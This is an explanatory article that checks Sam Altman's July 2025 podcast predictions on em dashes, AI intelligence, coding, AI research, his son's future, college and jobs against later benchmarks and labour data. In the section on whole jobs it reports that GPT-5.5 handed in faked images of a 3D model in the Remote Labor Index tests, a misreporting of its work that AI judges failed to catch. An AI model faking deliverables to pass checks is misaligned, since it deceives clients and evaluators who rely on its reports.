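# Sam Altman's July 2025 predictions on Theo Von's podcast, and how they turned out

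## What Altman said to Theo Von, and which claims can be checked

On 23 July 2025 the American comedian Theo Von released an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The interview is episode *#599* (2025) of Von's podcast, *This Past Weekend*. It runs for about an hour and a half with advertisements and ranges from fatherhood and college to jobs, privacy, data centres and whether Altman owns a bunker. The two men talked at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, published in *Fortune* on 24 July. Von asked questions as a curious outsider, and Altman mostly answered off the cuff.

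Neither man gives the date of the recording, but details in the conversation place it in late June or the first weeks of July 2025. Altman remembers hearing the news "when the US government bombed Iran recently", and those strikes took place on 22 June. He had spent part of the morning of the recording testing GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. OpenAI staff had also just shown Von a new product, and Von offered to cut his mention of it in case it was still secret. Any "soon" in the conversation is therefore counted from late June or early July.

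The podcast app Metacast generated the transcript with AI. The transcript has no speaker labels and spells ChatGPT several ways, so an odd word may be a transcription error. Press summaries need more caution. Lichtenberg wrote in *Fortune* that Altman warned someone else would build powerful AI if OpenAI did not move quickly, but the transcript contains no such warning. *Fortune* disclosed that it used generative AI to help with the first draft of that article.

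### ChatGPT in the summer of 2025

ChatGPT's answers come from a model, which is a trained AI system, and in July 2025 paying users could choose among several. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a model called o3 could search the web, analyse files, reason about images, run Python code and use stored information about the user. A slower version, o3-pro, suited hard questions worth waiting a few minutes for. GPT-4.1 specialised in programming. The voice mode could interpret between two languages throughout a conversation, though it occasionally produced stray noises that resembled advertisements or background music. Altman told Von that subscribers paid $20 a month and a few paid $200. By late September, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

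The product Von had just seen was an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. In the demonstration, an OpenAI employee had it buy something from a website and look for a restaurant table available at seven the next evening. Altman expected that booking a table by hand would soon feel like the Stone Age.

Altman thought the industry was losing interest in benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that researchers usually use to compare models. He likened competing on benchmark scores to chip makers' old race for more megahertz, which faded once buyers noticed that a computer with fewer megahertz could be faster. He said that what mattered now was who used a model and got value from it. That may be a fair view of the market, but it also means he gave no test score that anyone could check later.

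Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Altman didn't define it exactly or give a date for it. He said that people in the industry felt they were racing towards some milestone but disagreed about whether it was, for example, a system that does its own AI research and improves itself or one smarter than all of humanity put together. He had no particular milestone in mind himself.

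### How each kind of claim can be judged

Several of Altman's predictions are about the near future but carry no date. "Very soon, you can make any piece of software you want," he told Von, by describing it in English. He said an AI that could run OpenAI in his place was "probably not that long" off, then later in the conversation said "someday" and "maybe not even that far". Anyone checking these claims has to choose a deadline and decide what counts as success. For example, an AI that can build a calculator for splitting restaurant bills but not a bank's payment system would meet a loose reading of "any piece of software" but not a strict one.

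Other claims have no end date, so they can be settled in only one direction. Altman said that his baby son "will never ever be smarter than an AI". A single counterexample would refute that, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. He also told Von that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", referring to the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Enough construction would confirm that guess, but it can never be proven wrong because there is always more time for it to come true.

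Altman's guess about data centres also became more definite when it was repeated. He had just described visiting a site in Abilene, Texas, where about 5,000 people were building a facility of roughly one gigawatt, the largest ever by his account. He said it looked like a computer's motherboard from the air. Von pictured the metal-clad planets of science fiction and asked whether Altman knew where all this was heading. Altman guessed that data centres would cover "a lot of the world", but immediately added: "But I don't know because maybe we put them in space." He also raised the idea of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of machinery built around a star to collect its energy. The only thing he asserted "with conviction" was that the world needs a lot more processing power. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025), a list of highlights for the technology site eWeek,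 reported this as a prediction that demand "will require covering the planet in massive data centers". The article kept the remark about space but turned the guess into a requirement and extended it from "a lot of the world" to the whole planet. Altman specified no area, amount of power or year, so he can fairly be held only to the more modest claim that the world needs a lot more processing power.

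Many of his other answers were openly guesses. Asked whether his son would go to college, he said, "Probably not. If I had to guess." On whether most people would vote to stop AI, he said he had no data, but he bet that ChatGPT users would vote to keep it going and that most other people would vote to stop it. There is a standard way to score guesses like these if the forecaster gives a number. The Brier score takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower is better. If "probably" means 60% and the predicted event doesn't happen, the score is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. If "probably" means 95%, the score is 0.90, two and a half times as high. Altman never said what probability he meant, so a critic would have to choose one, and that choice would largely determine the score.

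Altman said "I'm scared of that" about what AI companions and all-day chatting might do to people's mental health, and admitted that he had no answer yet. His fear implies a forecast that the harm is likely enough to worry about, and later evidence can bear on that. But even if the harm never comes, the worry may still have been reasonable, and it may even have helped. Altman also wanted conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of legal protection that patients have with doctors, and said of the existing rules, "I think that's very screwed up." This was a wish, not a forecast, so we can check whether lawmakers did what he wanted, but it doesn't count against his foresight if they didn't.

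Altman gave no probabilities for his predictions and almost no dates. The clearest exception is education, which he said would look "very, very different" in 18 years, or about 2043. He also expected demand for intelligence and energy to keep climbing over "the next couple of decades". He repeatedly stressed how little anyone could know. Early on he said, "The thing I say all the time is no one knows what happens next," and later, describing himself as the adult in the room, he again said nobody knew where it was all going.

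Altman told Von that OpenAI tries to say what the possibilities are and which is most likely, and that "often we're right". At other times, he said, the outcome falls "in the broader set", and sometimes things go in a direction that nobody at the company had considered. By that standard, a forecaster gets some credit for merely mentioning an outcome, and Altman mentioned many. He gave Von two rival guesses about who would get rich from AI. He also said he did not think OpenAI's researchers would ever just push a button and go on vacation, but moments later allowed that maybe AI would be better than people at absolutely everything.

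So a single score for the episode, such as seven right out of ten, would mostly reflect the scorer's choices. A reader can still check whether events moved in the direction Altman described, and roughly how fast, but first has to decide what each claim means, which is awkward even for a tiny claim.

### The em dash promise

Near the end, Von asked why ChatGPT had "that hyphen thing". He meant the em dash, which many readers had come to treat as a sign of machine writing. Altman said that OpenAI has a team that decides how its models should behave, and that the company added more em dashes because a lot of users liked them. He said there were now too many, which he found quite annoying. "I think we'll get it fixed very soon," he said.

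This should be one of the easiest claims in the episode to check, because anyone can count dashes and "very soon" implies a short wait for a change to punctuation. Since the claim is a promise about Altman's own company's product, it tests whether OpenAI follows through more than how well he predicts.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025 and wrote in that day's notes that the new models followed custom instructions, the standing preferences saved in a user's ChatGPT settings, "more reliably". Two days later, a little over sixteen weeks after the episode came out, Altman wrote in a post reproduced by Digital Trends that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions. He called this a "small-but-happy win". According to heise online's report *Sam Altman*, OpenAI confirmed that the improvement depended on the user giving that instruction,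 so ChatGPT did not drop the dashes by default. Digital Trends added that asking for the same thing in an ordinary message might not work. The finer style controls that OpenAI introduced on 19 December let users adjust warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, but not dashes.

By mid-November, ChatGPT obeyed users who told it to stop using dashes. Altman kept his word if that counts as "fixed", but his complaint was that OpenAI put in too many dashes, which concerns what ChatGPT writes for the many people who never open the settings menu.

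Some measurements are available for that reading. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. In a separate run, Freeburg explicitly told four of the models not to use any. Freeburg also counted the em dashes in eight published essays written by people.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no instruction about style | Em dashes per 1,000 words, told to use none |
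|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| People (average) | 3.23 | not applicable |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were both in ChatGPT when Altman spoke. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by default it used fewer than half as many em dashes as the human essayists. The samples are small, and Freeburg used OpenAI's API, without any background instructions ChatGPT adds, so the exact rates in the app may differ. The drop from GPT-4.1 is still far too large to be noise. It is less clear how many em dashes are "too many", because the human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words, and GPT-4o was close to their average. The comparison with other companies' models broadly supports Altman's account of the cause. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes in about 40,000 words, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a developer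 tunes its model after the initial training.

Readers who are tired of em dashes might want a third test, whether they now see fewer of them, and the promise looks much worse on that test. In *em—ergence of the em—dash*, Czuma (2026) searched the discussion sections of medical preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, about 4% of those sections contained at least one em dash. The share was 20.3% in 2025 and 20.9% in the first four months of 2026. Czuma cannot show that AI wrote any particular paper. Scientists also use models from many companies, often on drafts that are months old by the time they post them, so OpenAI could have fixed the problem completely in its own models without changing the share much.

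The default rate is the fairest test because it measures what Altman complained about. On that test, OpenAI had fixed the problem by March 2026, within eight months of the episode. Freeburg did not test the versions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come sooner.

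## Smarter than people: GPT-5 and a child born in 2025

Altman's boldest claims on the podcast depend on the word "smarter", which he never defined. It could mean that AI scores higher than people on tests, such as maths problems with known answers. A more demanding meaning is that AI does whole jobs better, which involves working out what a client wants, using several programs together and noticing mistakes. AI could meet the first definition without meeting this one. The most demanding meaning is that AI is better at everything a person can do, including physical work and dealing with other people.

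### GPT-5 in the summer of 2025

When Von asked what he feared about AI, Altman described something that had happened that morning. Someone had emailed him a question he didn't quite understand. He gave it to the unreleased GPT-5, and "it answered it perfectly". Altman felt "useless relative to the AI" because he thought he should have been able to answer the question himself, but he got over it quickly and went back to work. The story is weak evidence because it concerns a single question, and Altman was judging the answer to a question he had not fully understood.

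Von later wondered whether people would end up working for an AI if it was the smartest thing in the room. Altman replied that GPT-5 was already "smarter than us in almost every way", then added, "And yet, here we are." He thought people could still do something very different from AI and cared about different things, but he wouldn't promise that this would last. His qualification makes the claim read much more like one about tests than one about nearly everything a person can do, because he was conceding that GPT-5's intelligence had not yet let it replace people.

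OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. At the launch, Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and called GPT-5 "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything", as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the model scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high school mathematicians, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real problems in existing software. OpenAI also gave it work tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics and sales, and it matched or outperformed experts in roughly half the cases. OpenAI's own results therefore supported Altman's claim much better for tests than for work.

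Rival models were close behind GPT-5 and sometimes ahead of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on the same software test, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GPT-5 also trailed competitors on some independent tests of abstract reasoning.

Many users were disappointed and posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). The Star's *OpenAI's GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day* (2025) also reported spelling mistakes. A technical fault explains some of this. GPT-5 was a group of models, with a router that sent easy questions to a fast one and hard questions to a slower one that reasoned before answering. The router broke for part of launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also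 removed older models that some users were attached to, and Altman told reporters at a dinner that the company "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history but judged GPT-5 clearly better than the company's earlier models at coding and creative writing.

The critic Gary Marcus said that nobody honest could still believe that "pure scaling", meaning building ever larger models with more computing power, would lead to human-level AI. Whether or not he was right about scaling, people who took the launch as a sign that progress was stalling were soon proved wrong.

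### Test scores since GPT-5

The steepest rise came in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier opened in July 2025, the month of the podcast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the AI newsletter Latent Space. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in the Chinese outlet QbitAI that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

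Benchmarks test AI on questions whose answers are already known, but AI has also proved new results in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute is over credit for the idea and doesn't affect whether the theorem is correct.

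OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which lets the model keep notes of its choice as it works. The 37-point gap suggests that a score can depend heavily on the software around the model. Still, if "smarter" means better at tests, Altman was mostly right about GPT-5, and the claim is much harder to dispute for Astra.

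### Whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to whether AI can do people's work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D models, architectural drawings, videos, games and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the original instructions and files, and human judges then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

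In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

That is more than a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, though better models were not the only cause. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that in the mid-2026 tests, a second agent played a demanding client, checking the files against the instructions and sending poor work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. This seems a fair way to test what AI can do, since a business could do the same, but it makes the earlier and later scores harder to compare.

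The same tests showed why the judges have to be people. In one project, GPT-5.5 handed in faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could catch this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. The AI judges that the researchers tried overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Epoch AI ran a similar test using 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Unlike the Remote Labor Index, this test gives credit for partly finished work, so 65% doesn't mean that the models could do two thirds of the jobs. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are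 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at useful work. Researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Real work also requires a model to find out for itself what it needs to know.

OpenAI has nevertheless suggested that it has reached artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). That suggestion is hard to reconcile with a model that matches professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used a looser definition, an AI as good as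 most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and still called Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and he noted that most jobs involve more than using a computer.

By late 2026, "smarter than us in almost every way" was a reasonable description of how the best models performed on tests. It was still an exaggeration of their ability to do whole jobs, and even more of an exaggeration for GPT-5, the model Altman was talking about.

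### Software from plain English

Altman promised that Von could soon make any software by describing it. The AI would write the code, fix the errors, put the app online and explain how to use it. Altman thought the world had many more good ideas than people who knew how to build them.

This came true for simple programs about two weeks after the episode. OpenAI said at the launch that GPT-5 could often produce a website, app or game from one prompt, and Axios thought the model was best at turning an idea into a website or app. Altman had been testing GPT-5 and told Von he didn't want to say too much about future launches, so he was probably describing a product he had already used.

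Coding agents have since become much more capable. Testers at Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ranked above it at the time on Epoch AI's combined score for coding tests, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

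But Altman said "any piece of software", and he expected a flood of new programs from people who hadn't been able to act on their ideas. So far, AI has increased coding more than finished software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads didn't rise to match either.

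The most likely explanation is that writing code was never the only obstacle. Someone still has to decide what is worth building, check that it works and persuade people to use it. The study is an imperfect test of Altman's claim, because a program that Von made for himself might never appear as a release, but it casts doubt on Altman's idea that a shortage of programmers held good ideas back. He was right that people who can't code would soon be able to make software, though he overstated the claim by saying "any".

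### Handing the computers to an AI researcher

Altman had no finish line in mind, but he said "some kind of very different new era" would begin when OpenAI preferred to give its research cluster, the computers on which it runs its AI experiments, to an AI researcher instead of its "brilliant team" of people. This is a better test than most of what he said because it concerns a decision that a company would have to make. Computing time is scarce and expensive, so OpenAI would hand it over only if the AI was better at the whole job, including choosing which experiments to run.

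In October 2025, three months after the episode, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. So OpenAI met the first target on time, by its own account. But an intern works under someone else's direction, and Altman's new era would need something closer to the system planned for 2028.

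Google DeepMind, OpenAI's rival, described a similar halfway stage in October 2026. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, sounded more impressed in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts can be true, since an AI can be very useful to researchers long before anyone would hand over control of their computers to it.

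The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, before OpenAI's own target, unless people deliberately slowed progress.

### The child who will never be smarter than an AI

Altman had already made the claim about his son in January 2025, before the boy was born, so it was not a reaction to GPT-5. On Adam Grant's podcast *Re:Thinking*, he said of AI, "Of course it's smarter than us," and he thought this would feel strange only to the generation living through the change (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*). He repeated the claim on OpenAI's podcast in June and added that his children would grow up "vastly more capable" than their parents because they would be so good at using AI (Freedman, 2025, *OpenAI CEO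 says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*).

He told Von that children born a few years earlier had "a brief period of time" when they were smarter than AI, and that his son would have none. He never spelled out the argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. AI is already smarter than an adult, or will be by the time the boy grows up.
2. AI will not become less capable after that.
3. The boy will grow up with roughly normal human abilities.
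4. So he will never be smarter than the best AI.

The argument is stronger than it sounds, because AI only has to stay ahead of one child as he grows, not beat every adult today. A toddler can't prove theorems or edit videos, and the boy, born in February 2025, won't turn 18 until 2043, so AI has until about then to reach the level of a capable adult.

ChatGPT is already ahead of Altman's son on tests, and the boy is very unlikely ever to catch up. But if "smarter" means better at everything a person can do, Altman's claim was false when he made it. Earlier in the interview he had marvelled at his four-month-old son grabbing things and passing them from hand to hand, which ChatGPT cannot do.

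For whole jobs, the answer depends on how fast AI improves over the next 17 years. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, when the boy will still be two. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, gives much later dates for when AI will outperform the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert surveyed that April and May expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047.

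If the later dates are right, the boy would be in his twenties before AI reached that level, but he would probably not be "smarter" than AI in the meantime. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every such occupation, so falling short in just one would delay it. To prove his father wrong, the boy himself would have to be better than the best AI across a wide range of work.

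The claim would be false if the best AI in 2043 still couldn't do many of the office jobs that a bright 18-year-old learns in a few months. Altman's son would then be smarter in the sense that matters to an employer. The claim could also fail if governments shut down the most powerful systems and only weak ones remained. Altman also told Von that people might one day build neural interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer. If his son had one, he might outdo any AI working alone, and people would have to decide whether that counted as being smarter.

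### College

Altman guessed that his son would probably not go to college, partly because the boy will grow up in a world where products and services have always been "way smarter" than he is. Education will feel very different in that world, Altman said. He also thought that college was already "maybe not working great for most people", and mentioned that he had finished only half of it himself.

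Even if AI knew more than any professor, students would still have reasons to go to college, such as making friends, getting a qualification and finding out what they want to do. Altman gave a good reason for caution a few minutes later, when he recalled that his teachers mistakenly thought Google would be "the end of education". He concluded that memorising facts mattered less but people could think better with the new tool, and he supposed the calculator had caused the same panic. Both examples suggest that colleges will change what they teach but keep their students.

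Altman's son could skip college for reasons unrelated to AI, since his father is a billionaire who dropped out. A better test than his choice will be how many other children born in 2025 enrol in 2043, and whether the rest have better options.

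## Jobs, and who shares the wealth

Altman told Von that "there will be some jobs that totally go away," but he expected new kinds of work to replace them, as happened after the Industrial Revolution. When machines took over physical labour, people panicked that there would be no jobs left, but then, in Altman's words, "we figured out new stuff to want."

### Why Altman expects new jobs

Altman argued on This Past Weekend that human wants are basically limitless. However rich people get, they want more things, better experiences and higher status, and they also like being useful to each other. So when machines make the old goods cheaply, people find something new to want, and others make a living by providing it. Altman pointed out that hardly anyone a century ago could have predicted his job or Von's. He added that people from before the Industrial Revolution might not think either was a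 real job, and that we would probably say the same about the jobs of 2125.

Even if wants are limitless and there is always more work to do, people may not be the ones doing it. A power loom could only weave, so weavers could move to work that machines couldn't do. An AI that was better than people at nearly everything would also be better at meeting their new wants. Altman expects AI to be good enough to run OpenAI, and he briefly conceded to Von that it might be better at "absolutely everything".

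Even then, some jobs might survive. Computing power is limited, so it could make sense to use AI for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. But employers would have little reason to pay a person more than AI would cost for the same task, and that cost could be very low.

Altman's argument therefore rests mostly on his other premise, that people care about people. Von complained about delivery apps on which several restaurants with different names are really the same robot kitchen. Altman replied that Von would rather buy from the man who has spent 20 years perfecting his pizza in a little shop on the corner. He also thought two AIs could probably already have a compelling conversation like theirs, but he wouldn't want to watch it. A better AI can't satisfy this preference for people, because the person is part of what the customer is paying for.

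That argument is convincing for podcasters and musicians, and perhaps for historians, whose future Von had asked about. It is much less convincing for office work, since few people care who processed their insurance claim. Even the pizza maker might lose customers if the robot made much better pizza at half the price.

### Hiring since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on American jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups. Jobs near the top are "AI-exposed".

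Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs now have about 89 and the others about 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers say that young workers in exposed jobs are 19% behind their peers, up from 15% in July 2025, the month of the podcast.

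Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than firing a fifth of those they had. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. There was also no sign of a wider collapse, as employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

It is harder to say whether AI caused the gap. The gap persisted when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it as a helper. A general slump in hiring wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

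However, trends in exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also bigger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study and thought the case for blaming AI was flawed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their own findings descriptive, not proof of cause.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a second estimate, for all white-collar work, by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the researchers think most of the missing workers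 were never hired. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. *Three Million Missing Jobs* (Levanon) extended the faster growth of 2015–19 for a similar group of industries and found about twice as many missing jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also explain part of the shortfall, as the report acknowledges. RAISE US is also not neutral, since it exists to help workers adapt to AI and its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

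Evidence from other countries is weaker. Statistics Canada found that AI was not necessarily to blame for young people's difficulty finding work, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

In France, DG Trésor, the finance ministry's economics department, sees an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers that could be linked to AI. But it says it is too early to measure the overall effect, and it warns that some firms blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report that firms in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

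Altman's claim that some jobs will totally disappear has not come true on a large scale, though he set no deadline. Growth in other kinds of work is consistent with his view that new jobs replace old ones, but the data can't show whether people who would once have started their careers in office jobs are now finding equally good work.

### The kids and the parents

When Von asked how parents should prepare their children for AI, Altman said, "I actually think the kids will be fine. I'm worried about the parents." He argued that people who grow up with a technology always become fluent in it and learn the new jobs, but that a 50-year-old may not manage to adapt to a very different way of working.

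So far, AI seems to be hurting young workers most. The table shows Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimates of how employment changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with the least exposed fifth. The last column adjusts for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

| Age | Difference in percentage points | Difference after accounting for education |
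|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the results for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the one that adjusts for education barely is. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so a general slump in the job market for graduates could explain about half of the gap. But AI may be causing that slump, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

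None of this refutes Altman's prediction, because it was about children who grow up with AI. The youngest workers in the study were already about 18 to 22 when ChatGPT came out, and Altman's baby son won't look for a job until the 2040s.

But the results do weaken his reasoning, because being quick to learn a new tool is little help to someone who can't get hired. Older workers already have jobs, and they know things they learned through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Older workers aren't necessarily safe, though. When firms rarely fire but rarely hire, a 50-year-old who loses a job may have great trouble finding another.

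Altman also worried that AI would take away people's sense of purpose. He took comfort from programmers, whose work AI had already changed a lot. He hadn't heard any of them say their jobs had lost meaning, and he thought they still enjoyed working "at a higher level". This is weak evidence because it leaves out anyone who quit programming or never got a first job in it. These programmers also still direct the AI, so we can't infer much about how they would feel if it no longer needed direction.

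### An AI chief executive

Altman expected AI to take his own job too, and he told Von that this would be "awesome" because he would find something else to do. His main argument for an AI chief executive was that it could talk to every OpenAI employee and every ChatGPT user each day and take in everything they told it, which he can't do. He thought it would make better decisions in many cases.

Altman went further three months later in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, on Conversations with Tyler. He said "shame on me" if OpenAI didn't become the first big company with an AI in charge. He expected AI to do most of the work of running a significant division of OpenAI within "some small single-digit number of years". He thought the main cause of delay might be that people trust other people more than AI, "even if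 that's irrational". With Von, he had treated the same preference as a reason for optimism about jobs.

By May 2026, Altman had tried handing part of his job to an AI, which answered his Slack messages and emails and introduced itself as "Sam's AI", but he had gone back to answering some himself. He said this work took up a huge amount of his time and he couldn't imagine outsourcing it to an AI anytime soon, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026).

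The two positions are compatible if an AI makes the decisions and a person does the talking, and Altman had suggested to Cowen that he might stay on for the public side of the job. But the experiment undercuts his argument to Von that an AI chief executive would do better partly because it could talk to everyone at OpenAI every day. That ability is of limited use if people would rather hear from Altman.

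### What Altman was "delighted to be wrong" about

Altman made that remark at a conference held by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. He also said he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about.

He hadn't told Von anything that specific. The mistaken forecast seems to be an older one, since he said at the conference that OpenAI had been "pretty wrong" about AI's social and economic effects when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. In August 2026 he recalled expecting much more disruption very quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023, especially in the software business, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

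Altman's predictions on the podcast were also milder than some of his other statements. At a Federal Reserve conference the same month, he singled out customer support as work that AI would take over completely. That hasn't happened. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, analyzed the payroll data and found that employment fell among young customer service workers but stayed fairly stable or grew among older ones.

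Altman has given two explanations for the slow pace of job losses. In May he said that jobs have a "human part" that AI can't replace. In August he said that the economy "just has so much inertia", because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. If customers and colleagues want to deal with a person, many jobs are permanently safe, whereas inertia would only delay the losses.

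By October he sounded closer to the second view. He told students at Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of today's jobs, at least as people do them now, though more slowly than many expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

Altman may have conceded too much in May. The evidence of harm is strongest in entry-level white-collar work, even if firms have cut jobs by not hiring rather than by firing people. He also had a reason to calm fears of a jobs apocalypse, because OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing in the following weeks.

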